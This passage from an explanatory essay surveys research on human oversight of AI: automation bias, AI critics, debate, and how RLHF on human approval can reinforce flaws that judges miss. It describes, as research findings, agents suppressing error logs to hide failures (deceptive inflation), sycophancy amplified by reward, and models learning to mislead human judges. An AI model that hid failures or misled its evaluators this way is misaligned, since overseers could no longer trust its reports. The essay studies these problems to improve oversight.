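Participants' written explanations suggest why. One person found no information that disputed GPT-4's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another decided that some evidence met several exceptions to the rule against hearsay, and saw no argument for the other option. A third couldn't understand enough of a legal question to decide and sided with the AI because it is right more often than not, a strategy that can score 75% but can never expose a mistake.

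Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that a search never turns up a contradiction when it is. If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20) ≈ 94%

If the search would expose only 10% of wrong answers, the chance rises to just 77%. A surgeon looking into a surgical question might be in the first case. A layperson with 20 minutes is probably closer to the second, but may feel just as thorough.

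Wrong answers contain many true statements, so someone who looks up the claims one by one will mostly find support and can still miss a subtle flaw. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

GPT-4's research questions didn't help much, partly because many of them were poor. For each of the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged whether each of its six questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, only 39% would, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants who relied on these questions were checking what the system under review had suggested.

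The researchers also had ten people answer the questions using only the web. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that this group also averaged 73%, but its scores varied far more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, but the results are what one would expect if seeing the model's answer pulled both strong and weak participants towards the model's own score.

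In the main experiment, everyone in the two large groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so comparing those groups can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the answer first. The participants were laypeople working on specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using stronger methods of oversight, might show less bias.

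Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes may not be enough, because these participants already knew that. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a separate experiment on AI-assisted classification, in which 93% of the people who received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. But among those who noticed any, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

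### When teachers trusted an AI's mark

People's trust in machines varies with the situation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, telling some that a person had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Since nothing else differed, any difference in how the teachers corrected the mark must have come from what they were told about its source.

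A report by 장 in the Korean newspaper Herald Business describes a study of 1,339 working teachers from across Greece. In one condition, the work deserved 8 out of 10 but had been given a 5. Teachers who thought the mark came from an AI corrected it less than those who thought it came from a colleague, and their final marks were 22% further from the correct one. In the other condition, the work deserved 2 but had been given a 5. Teachers lowered this mark by similar amounts whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague.

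The teachers seem to have treated strictness as a sign of expertise. They rated the AI as more competent and responsible when its mark was too harsh, but doubted its ability, fairness and intentions when its mark was generous. A general tendency to believe machines doesn't explain this result, because it would have produced an effect in both conditions.

The effect was strongest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology. Humanities teachers also relied on the AI more than mathematics and science teachers, perhaps because they had no marking scheme that would clearly prove it wrong. Subgroup comparisons often turn up differences by chance, so these findings are less secure than the main one. Still, they suggest that a developer could not avoid automation bias just by hiring younger or better-educated judges.

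In a survey after the experiment, few of the teachers said they believed AI could mark fairly, yet they had changed its harsh marks less.

Other professionals trust AI too little. In a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online also adjusted their judgements too little in response to the AI's predictions, but still made less effort when the AI was confident.

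### Twice as much to review

A judge's effort also depends on how much work is waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Developers reached the target after ten months, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

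The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved pull requests without comment. This caused no obvious problems. Developers did not revert a larger share of the changes, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

Perhaps the code was as good as before and the automated reviewers had already raised the points that people used to make. But these measures include only the flaws somebody noticed during the study. The clash in the hospital plan would not have changed either measure until someone restored a backup. He and colleagues also studied just one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

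Public projects show a similar decline in discussion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured reviews of pull requests in open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026, the rate of comments on changes with detectable AI use had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level. For other changes it had fallen to 46%, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation, although some of those changes may have involved undetected AI use. The share of these other changes that received at least one formal review from a person stayed at about 80%, so an organisation that counted only completed reviews would have missed the decline in discussion.

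### Critiques written by AI

If people don't have time to find flaws, an AI system could find them instead. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training language models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the passage described adventures with a king who turned out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game. A hurried reader could miss this omission but easily confirm it once somebody has pointed it out.

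People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Readers who had critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often, which is a large relative improvement.

Most of the flaws that people reported with the model's help came directly from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as the number of flaws people found without help. If the total rose by half, people with help contributed only about half as many points of their own as people without it. They may have had no need to write down problems the model had already listed, but they may also have searched less.

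Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model could recognise but not explain. They trained the same models both to say whether a summary contained a flaw and to write a critique identifying one. If a model is much better at recognising flaws than at explaining them, some of what it detects isn't reaching the judge. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that their ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognise them. A judge who gets a warning without an explanation is in much the same position as someone listening to the database engineer who is sure that a plan will fail but can't name the parts that clash.

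McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to computer code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the McAleese team's critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. McAleese's team also described a trade-off in which a critic that lists more possible bugs catches more real ones but also reports more that don't exist.

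This trade-off persists in newer models. The ones that found nearly all of the planted errors in medical papers also reported many other supposed errors. The judge has to decide which criticisms are real, and the Greek trial gives some reason to worry about how well judges will do this. If people treat harshness as a sign of competence, they may be too willing to accept faults that an AI critic has made up.

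### Whether people add anything to a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who answered difficult questions while talking to a chatbot that was often wrong did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts. If that is why they succeeded, people can supervise a system that knows more than they do by questioning it well.

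Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. One of the two sets of questions tested factual knowledge. On that set, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, while people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none.

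A made-up example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, for an expected score of 55. The chatbot gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the chatbot on the other 60, their expected score is 40 + 42 = 82. That beats both scores, even though the person caught no chatbot errors on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. If the chatbot improves to 98%, the same strategy yields 98.8, so the person adds less than one point.

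The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. On the other set of questions, about long stories that people had only five minutes to read, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. Prior knowledge would not have helped there, so the strategy can't explain why people did well on that set.

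In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They gave 192 people four specialist questions each, with two possible answers per question. The chatbot, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly, a score of 75%. People working alone got 55% right, barely better than guessing. After talking to the chatbot, they got 69%, still significantly worse than the chatbot's score. Another group first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer, and then talked to it. This group got 73%, not significantly different from the chatbot's score.

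Both groups would have done slightly better overall by copying the chatbot's answers. But on the questions the chatbot got wrong, people who had read the paired arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 cases where the chatbot had originally got it wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people drew out contradictory statements, put together the answer from several replies, or did both. So cross-examination sometimes works, but it would probably fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

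### Which adviser debate has to beat

Experiments on debate with human judges look more favourable, though much depends on what debate is compared with. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, and *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, both compared debate with consultancy. In both studies the researchers told the single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with this kind of consultancy.

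A judge who always believes such an adviser will be right only 50% of the time. Khan's team found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their verdicts worse. The comparison therefore shows how well judges resist a persuasive case for a false answer, and debate seems to help them do so.

In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any method of oversight had done better than judges advised this way by a leading model.

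Assigning the wrong answer half the time is a reasonable way to imitate a system that may be trying to mislead its judge. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems now, and it tests whether debate is worth the effort when trusting the model already works most of the time. But a method could do well when answers are assigned and still make verdicts worse when the model is right 95% of the time.

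In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the harder comparison, between debate and open consultancy, with language models as the judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent overall advantage, but the judges did better with it when the stronger model had preferred the wrong answer. The paired arguments had a similar effect on people in the preliminary experiment. This may be more useful for catching flaws than a higher average score.

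### Showing people evidence without a verdict

What an AI assistant shows a judge can matter as much as how good the assistant is. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right, but lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

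Explanations with these effects would raise overall accuracy by about 2 points if the advice is right 75% of the time, and by almost 4 points if it is right 95% of the time. So the explanations would look more valuable as the AI improved, even though they would still make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a form of help without this drawback. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers then showed different parts of this output to different groups of people, using 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure.

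People who saw both the reasoning and the verdict were up to 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right, but significantly less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and quotations improved from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference in either case, possibly because people ignored them.

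Quotations may work better because people have to draw their own conclusions from them. A fact-checker can also find the right web page and then misread it, so its evidence may be useful even when its verdict is wrong. Quoting web pages would help less with the hospital plan, because no web page covers whether parts 4 and 9 are compatible. The nearest equivalent would be to show the judge the relevant lines from both parts side by side.

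The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working without help averaged 83% accuracy across the full set of sentences, up from 75%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, including the verdict and the confidence level, made people less accurate than having no help.

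### When to use a person's verdict

Developers can also collect verdicts from people and an AI system separately and choose between them, instead of helping people judge. Jain and colleagues ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave its most common verdict. They used that verdict if the share was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several people otherwise.

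The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the people's majority verdicts were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority verdicts were 71.3% accurate. Using the majority verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because it comes from only 15% of the sentences.

This method can work even if people are less accurate than the AI overall, but only if the AI's confidence shows which cases it is likely to get wrong and people do better on those cases. If people and the AI find the same cases hard for the same reasons, handing the decision to people achieves nothing.

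Giving people the quotations as well raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Part of the increase may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, combining the fact-checker's verdicts with those of experienced people who had no help gave 90.3% accuracy.

Some judgements have no reference answer to score either side against. In an online post about the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain essential because an action counts as aligned with human values only if people endorse it. A commenter replied that people give different answers in different contexts, and that an AI that could accurately predict a committee's verdict would make the committee unnecessary. Bridgers answered that someone would still have to check that the predictions were accurate. Her reply doesn't resolve the commenter's first point,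 because people whose answers vary with context would also be an inconsistent standard for checking the predictions.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested both approaches on a wider range of tasks. They collected verdicts from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether a plan for an AI agent was safe. The majority verdict of three people working without help was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The two often made different mistakes. People were right on 12.7% of all questions where Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which verdict to use would score

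65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The researchers then gave people help. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet had got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. People's answers had become more like Sonnet's, and the share of all its answers that they could correct fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

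A second version used decomposition, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people had little to do except review its answers.

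On the safety questions, people without help wrongly accepted 10.3% of detailed but unsafe plans. With the two kinds of help, they wrongly accepted 18.8% and 15.1%. They also got better at recognising safe plans, so someone who looked only at the overall score would miss the problem.

Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups may account for some of the results. The assistants also had no web search on questions that required looking things up, unlike the models in the comparison. But the pattern matches the findings of Khanna's team and Jain's team, in which advice helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

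Choosing between the verdicts was also difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, measures of confidence and kinds of help. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate of the two sources alone. The measures of confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 73% of the time. The same figure for agreement among the three human judges was 64%.

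Any rule that sends people only low-confidence answers also lets confident errors through without review. If the model that wrote the hospital plan had reported high confidence in the plan's backups, the plan would pass before a pharmacist or a database engineer had seen it.

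## How missed flaws enter the learned reward

If a hospital's own reviewer overlooks a flaw in a plan, the damage is limited to that hospital. A contractor who overlooks it while rating plans for training also influences how the model writes its next plans. The argument that this spreads subtle flaws has three premises:

1. Training fits the reward to approval, because it has no access to true quality.
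2. On complex work, approval departs from true quality in a consistent direction, since judges tend to miss the same flaws.
3. Training moves a model's outputs towards whatever earns a high reward, including outputs whose approval exceeds their quality.

If all three conditions hold, training can make some subtle flaws more common even while the work improves on average. Whether it does depends on how often judges miss a flaw and what else the flaw changes.

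### Random mistakes and shared ones

The first premise mostly describes how the reward is learned. The preference formula converts the difference in rewards, r(A) − r(B), into the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and developers fit the rewards using only the judges' verdicts.

One objection is that raters' verdicts are too erratic to count as anyone's approval. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how people in a dataset called PRISM scored answers to similar prompts. The typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they rated, though software chose the pairs, so some answers may have deserved different scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their preferences, and that reward models absorbed the resulting errors without any visible change in standard performance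 measures.

Inconsistency does limited harm if it is random. Suppose judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but a fraction ε of verdicts get flipped by accident, whatever the answers are like. The recorded preference for A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.2, this equals 0.74. The fitted gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still has the higher reward. This is true for any flip rate below one half, so developers can make up for random errors by collecting more verdicts.

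Collecting verdicts from more judges doesn't correct for a flaw that most of them miss. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a hospital plan that contains a clash to one that doesn't, because most of them miss the clash and the plan reads well. A majority of nine judges will choose the flawed plan 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges will choose it more than 99.99% of the time. Extra verdicts therefore increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

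Judges can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay per item, which encourages everyone to cut corners. They also cite Saunders and colleagues, who found that people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state while they work systematically distort their labels. If a whole team is tired by the end of a shift and skips the appendices, its members will still agree with one another, so a developer who checks only for agreement won't notice the missed errors.

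### When a flaw pays

Training favours a flaw that judges usually miss only if the flaw comes with something they like. If 94% of judges miss a flaw that makes no other difference to a plan, the flawed plan still scores slightly worse on average, because the other 6% mark it down.

Suppose a flaw costs c points when a judge sees it, judges miss it with probability m, and the flawed version looks better by d points. The flawed version earns a higher average score when

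(1 − m)c < d

If judges deduct 5 points for a flaw they notice (c = 5) and the flawed version otherwise gains 0.5 points (d = 0.5), it scores higher on average once the miss rate m exceeds 0.9. The contractor who compares four random pairs of parts in the hospital plan misses the clash 94% of the time. The clash therefore lowers the plan's score by 0.3 points on average, while leaving out the dull section on converting backups raises it by 0.5. Peer reviewers missed about 70% of the errors planted in medical papers. At that rate, a flaw with the same 5-point deduction would lower the score by 1.5 points on average, so the flawed version would have to look at least 1.5 points better in other ways to make up for it.

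Training on human approval is most likely to reinforce missed flaws that save work or improve appearances. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data that people prefer a fluent wrong answer and that longer answers look more helpful to them. Similarly, an invented reference makes a paper look better researched, and an answer without caveats sounds more confident. But a misplaced decimal point has no such benefit, so training on approval should still discourage it, if only weakly.

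The inequality assumes that judges give scores. With pairwise comparisons, a judge who spots a disaster can only prefer the other plan, just as a judge with a mild dislike would. With the same numbers, the preference formula gives a judge who sees the clash a 1% chance of picking the flawed plan, and a judge who misses it a 62% chance. The flawed plan wins most comparisons once m exceeds about 80%. Making the flaw ten times as harmful would raise the threshold for scores from 90% to 99% but leave the threshold for comparisons at about 80%.

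A few careful checks can reverse the outcome. Suppose a database engineer audits one plan in 20 and always finds the clash. The detection rate rises from 6% to 11%, the expected penalty rises to 0.54 points, and the sound plan now scores slightly higher than the flawed one. With comparisons, the engineer would have to audit about 15% of the plans to reverse the outcome. Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2016, in which the system is shown its true reward on a small fraction of occasions. The audits work only if they can find the flaw.

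### How training magnifies a small advantage

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's plans contain the clash, and the reward scores those plans 0.2 points higher than the others. With β = 1, their share rises to 23%. With β = 0.1, which allows much more drift from the starting model, it rises to 65%. If the engineer's audits change the reward so that it scores those plans slightly lower than the others, their share falls to about 15% with β = 0.1.

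Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For a given prompt, ideal training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers with the trait than among those without it. The theorem covers any trait, though they focused on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards often favoured sycophantic answers, and such differences in reward changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

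Optimisation amplifies an existing bias in the reward without creating one. The theorem also shows that reweighting the starting model's answers can't change how common a flaw is if the model never produces that flaw or always does.

Average scores can be misleading because strong optimisation depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose all sound answers score 0, while 90% of flawed answers score −1 and the other 10% score +1. Flawed answers are worse on average, and with β = 1 training makes them rarer. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.25, the few that score +1 gain so much weight that flawed answers become more common overall. So even if a developer finds that judges usually punish a flaw, training could still make it more common.

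### Keeping only what judges approve

A simpler way to train on approval is to generate many outputs, discard those that judges reject, and train the model on the rest. Suppose a model's outputs fall into three groups:

| Output | Share at first | Chance of approval | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 90% | 59% |
| Plainly flawed | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| Subtly flawed | 20% | 85% | 28% |

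If the trained model reproduces the mix of outputs the judges approved, the share of correct outputs rises from 40% to 59%. But when the same judges review new outputs, they accept 64% of the flawed ones, up from 42%. Their skill hasn't changed, but selection has removed most of the errors they could see, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

Judges missing 85% of one kind of error and 20% of another is enough to cause this, even if the model has no intent to mislead them and doesn't know they exist.

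Using only approved outputs still helps, because it lowers the share that are wrong from 41% to 33%. Repeating the selection also helps in this example. After ten rounds, 78% of outputs are correct and almost all the rest are subtly flawed, with a false acceptance rate of about 85%. The share of correct outputs keeps rising only because judges approve them slightly more often than subtly flawed ones. If judges approved subtly flawed outputs 92% of the time, those outputs would replace the correct ones after enough rounds.

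Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of all answers that are correct, T is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and F is the false acceptance rate. Generating more answers changes none of these numbers. Someone who kept asking the original model for new answers until the judge approved one would therefore get a correct answer at most 59% of the time.

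Adding judges helps while plain errors remain, because a majority vote catches more of them. If three judges vote independently on the original outputs, the share of approved outputs that are correct rises from 59% to 63%. But the vote also raises the chance of approving a subtly flawed output from 85% to 94%, since most judges miss the flaw. Once the plain errors are gone, voting can slightly lower the correct share. With two correct outputs for every subtly flawed one, three judges lower it from 67.9% to 67.4%. Iyengar proved that, with enough candidate answers, voting does harm whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. AI judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on the GPQA science questions.

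### Judges who see only part of what happened

The contractor could see the whole hospital plan but had too little time to check it. In other cases, the judge never sees some of what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In one example, an AI agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for computing. The judge sees only a log of messages. The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs success or failure, or add an instruction that suppresses error messages. It can also stop after installing the driver.

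Installing only the driver earns 1 point, and installing both the driver and CUDA earns 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points because the user would rather know about it. Suppose r is 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. Installing it normally then earns 3.5 points on average, while installing it with errors suppressed earns 3, so the agent should do the former.

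The judge can't tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop after the driver, because the log shows only the driver either way. A judge who considers the two equally likely will value the log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a failure that appears in the log. Suppressing errors therefore seems to be worth 4.5 points on average, so RLHF selects it. In general, hiding failures increases the reward unless the judge thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

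Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a system's behaviour looks better to the judge than the truly best behaviour does, and the judge overestimates its value by more than they would overestimate the best behaviour's.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point. A judge who is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt, even though it usually fails. This is called overjustification, in which a system does worse at the task in order to correct a judge's underestimate.

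In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a conversation with Filan, Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrated both problems with examples from his childhood. A child who wants to go and play can sweep debris under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry the broom past his parents while they watch television so that they know he is cleaning, which is overjustification. Emmons stressed that the definition of deception doesn't require a system to model the judge's mind, since it can arrive at the behaviour by trial and error.

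The main theorem rests on a simple identity. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Lang and colleagues proved that when the learned reward and the true reward favour different behaviours, the judge must overestimate the behaviour RLHF selects more, or underestimate it less, than the truly best behaviour. This follows because the selected behaviour looks better to the judge but is worth less. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest learned reward. It does not establish how often these errors occur or how much true reward is lost.

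Even if developers knew exactly what a judge would believe after reading each log, they might not be able to infer from the verdicts what the judge wants. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't show how much the judge values each case separately. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four small simulations. A version that took the judge's beliefs into account chose correctly in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

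The analysis assumes that judges weigh probabilities perfectly. Real people don't, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their model is also relevant when a judge has all the information but no time to read it, since any part of the plan that goes unread is effectively missing. The hospital plan that leaves the backups alone without saying so resembles the quiet log. A plan padded with pages of reassuring checks that the hospital didn't need would be overjustified.

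### Replacing approval with automatic checks

Developers can stop relying on human verdicts wherever a program can check the work. A test that restored an old backup into the new software would catch the clash almost every time. That would reduce m from 94% to nearly zero, and no advantage in style could then make up for the flaw.

Someone has to think of each test, just as someone has to check that a Lean proof establishes the intended statement. Even experts make mistakes in answer keys. A missing test is in one way worse than a careless judge, because the judge might still notice a problem that nobody anticipated.

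Software tests only run the code, so confident writing can't affect their results. This makes them useful for separating selection from persuasion. Iyengar found that, on three collections of programming problems, wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when they came from more capable models. The false acceptance rate rose in the selection example for a similar reason, since the remaining errors were ones the check didn't cover.

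Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. A wrong program has the same chance of passing on every attempt, so no amount of computing can raise accuracy above a certain limit. When they counted the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They note that developers use the same kind of filtering to choose training data for reasoning models, so gaps in the tests can affect training too.

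AI graders can judge work that no simple test covers, but they share blind spots with each other, as people do. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If developers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's, a grader that accepts the same subtle flaws as people will look accurate.

Automatic checks still remove a lot of error, especially on tasks with clear criteria for success. They also let people put their judgement into designing a test instead of grading each output. This is better because a team can spend weeks on a test that it will use a million times. The flaws that survive are likely to be ones nobody thought to test for.

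### Whether a model can learn more than its labels contain

A capable model might also infer what judges meant to reward and ignore their mistakes. It may have already learned in earlier training that restored backups need matching drug codes. The verdicts would then only have to train it to favour good plans in general.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, using a weak model in place of the human judge. The experiment had three steps:

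1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much stronger model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

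If accuracy were 60% for the weak model, 70% for the strong model trained on weak labels, and 80% for the strong model trained on correct labels, the share would be one half.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own predictions when they contradicted the labels raised this to nearly 80%. So a model can be more accurate than its supervisor. The strong models copied some of the weak model's mistakes, but larger strong models copied fewer.

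The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task closest to the problem here. Strong models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first to continue the conversations in the dataset, without showing them the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Even full recovery on this task would not have answered the question, because the "correct" labels were human preferences between ChatGPT's answers. A perfect score would mean predicting human approval perfectly, so if people had missed a flaw, the best possible reward model in the experiment would have missed it too.

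In a follow-up test, Burns and colleagues gave strong models two sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different types of error. The models became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but improved very little on them when the errors followed a pattern the models could reproduce. Human errors may be closer to the second type, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The researchers warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which would make human mistakes easy to copy.

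Another option is to train only on work that people can judge reliably and hope that the training carries over to harder work. When the same team trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better than before on the hardest puzzles.

Later theoretical work also suggests that the quality of supervision limits how well a model trained on it can perform. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors that depend on how accurate the weak supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper also warns against training for too long, because the strong model starts to fit its supervisor's mistakes. This is a problem for developers, who would need some correct labels to know when to stop.

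### Whether being right is the easiest way to win approval

The most optimistic reply is that a model gains little from flaws, because judges tend to like correct answers. The InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and in the selection example the share of correct outputs rose in every round. When a model has learned a country's capital, stating it is at least as easy as inventing a plausible alternative, and judges won't mark the true answer down.

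This reply is strongest when a correct answer takes no more work to produce than a wrong one and looks just as good. The hospital plan meets neither condition, because converting the backups takes extra work and makes the plan duller.

The reply also assumes that the model produces correct work often enough for training to reinforce it. In the selection example, judges approved subtly flawed outputs more than four times as often as plainly flawed ones, but approved correct outputs only 1.06 times as often as subtly flawed ones. Training on approval therefore shifts the model strongly from visible errors to hidden ones, but only weakly from hidden errors to correct work.

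That difference matters more on a harder task. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% are subtly flawed and 75% are plainly flawed, and each kind has the same chance of approval as before. One round of selection raises the share of correct outputs from 5% to 12%, and the share of subtly flawed ones from 20% to 47%. A more capable model would start with more correct outputs, but developers tend to give such models harder work.

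## Whether training on approval makes flaws harder to see

In the selection example, judges accepted a larger share of the flawed outputs after training, but the numbers were made up. To show the same effect with real models and people, researchers have to give judges wrong answers from before and after training and compare the share they accept from each group.

### An experiment with 45 judges

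Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The team first trained them to imitate existing answers, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

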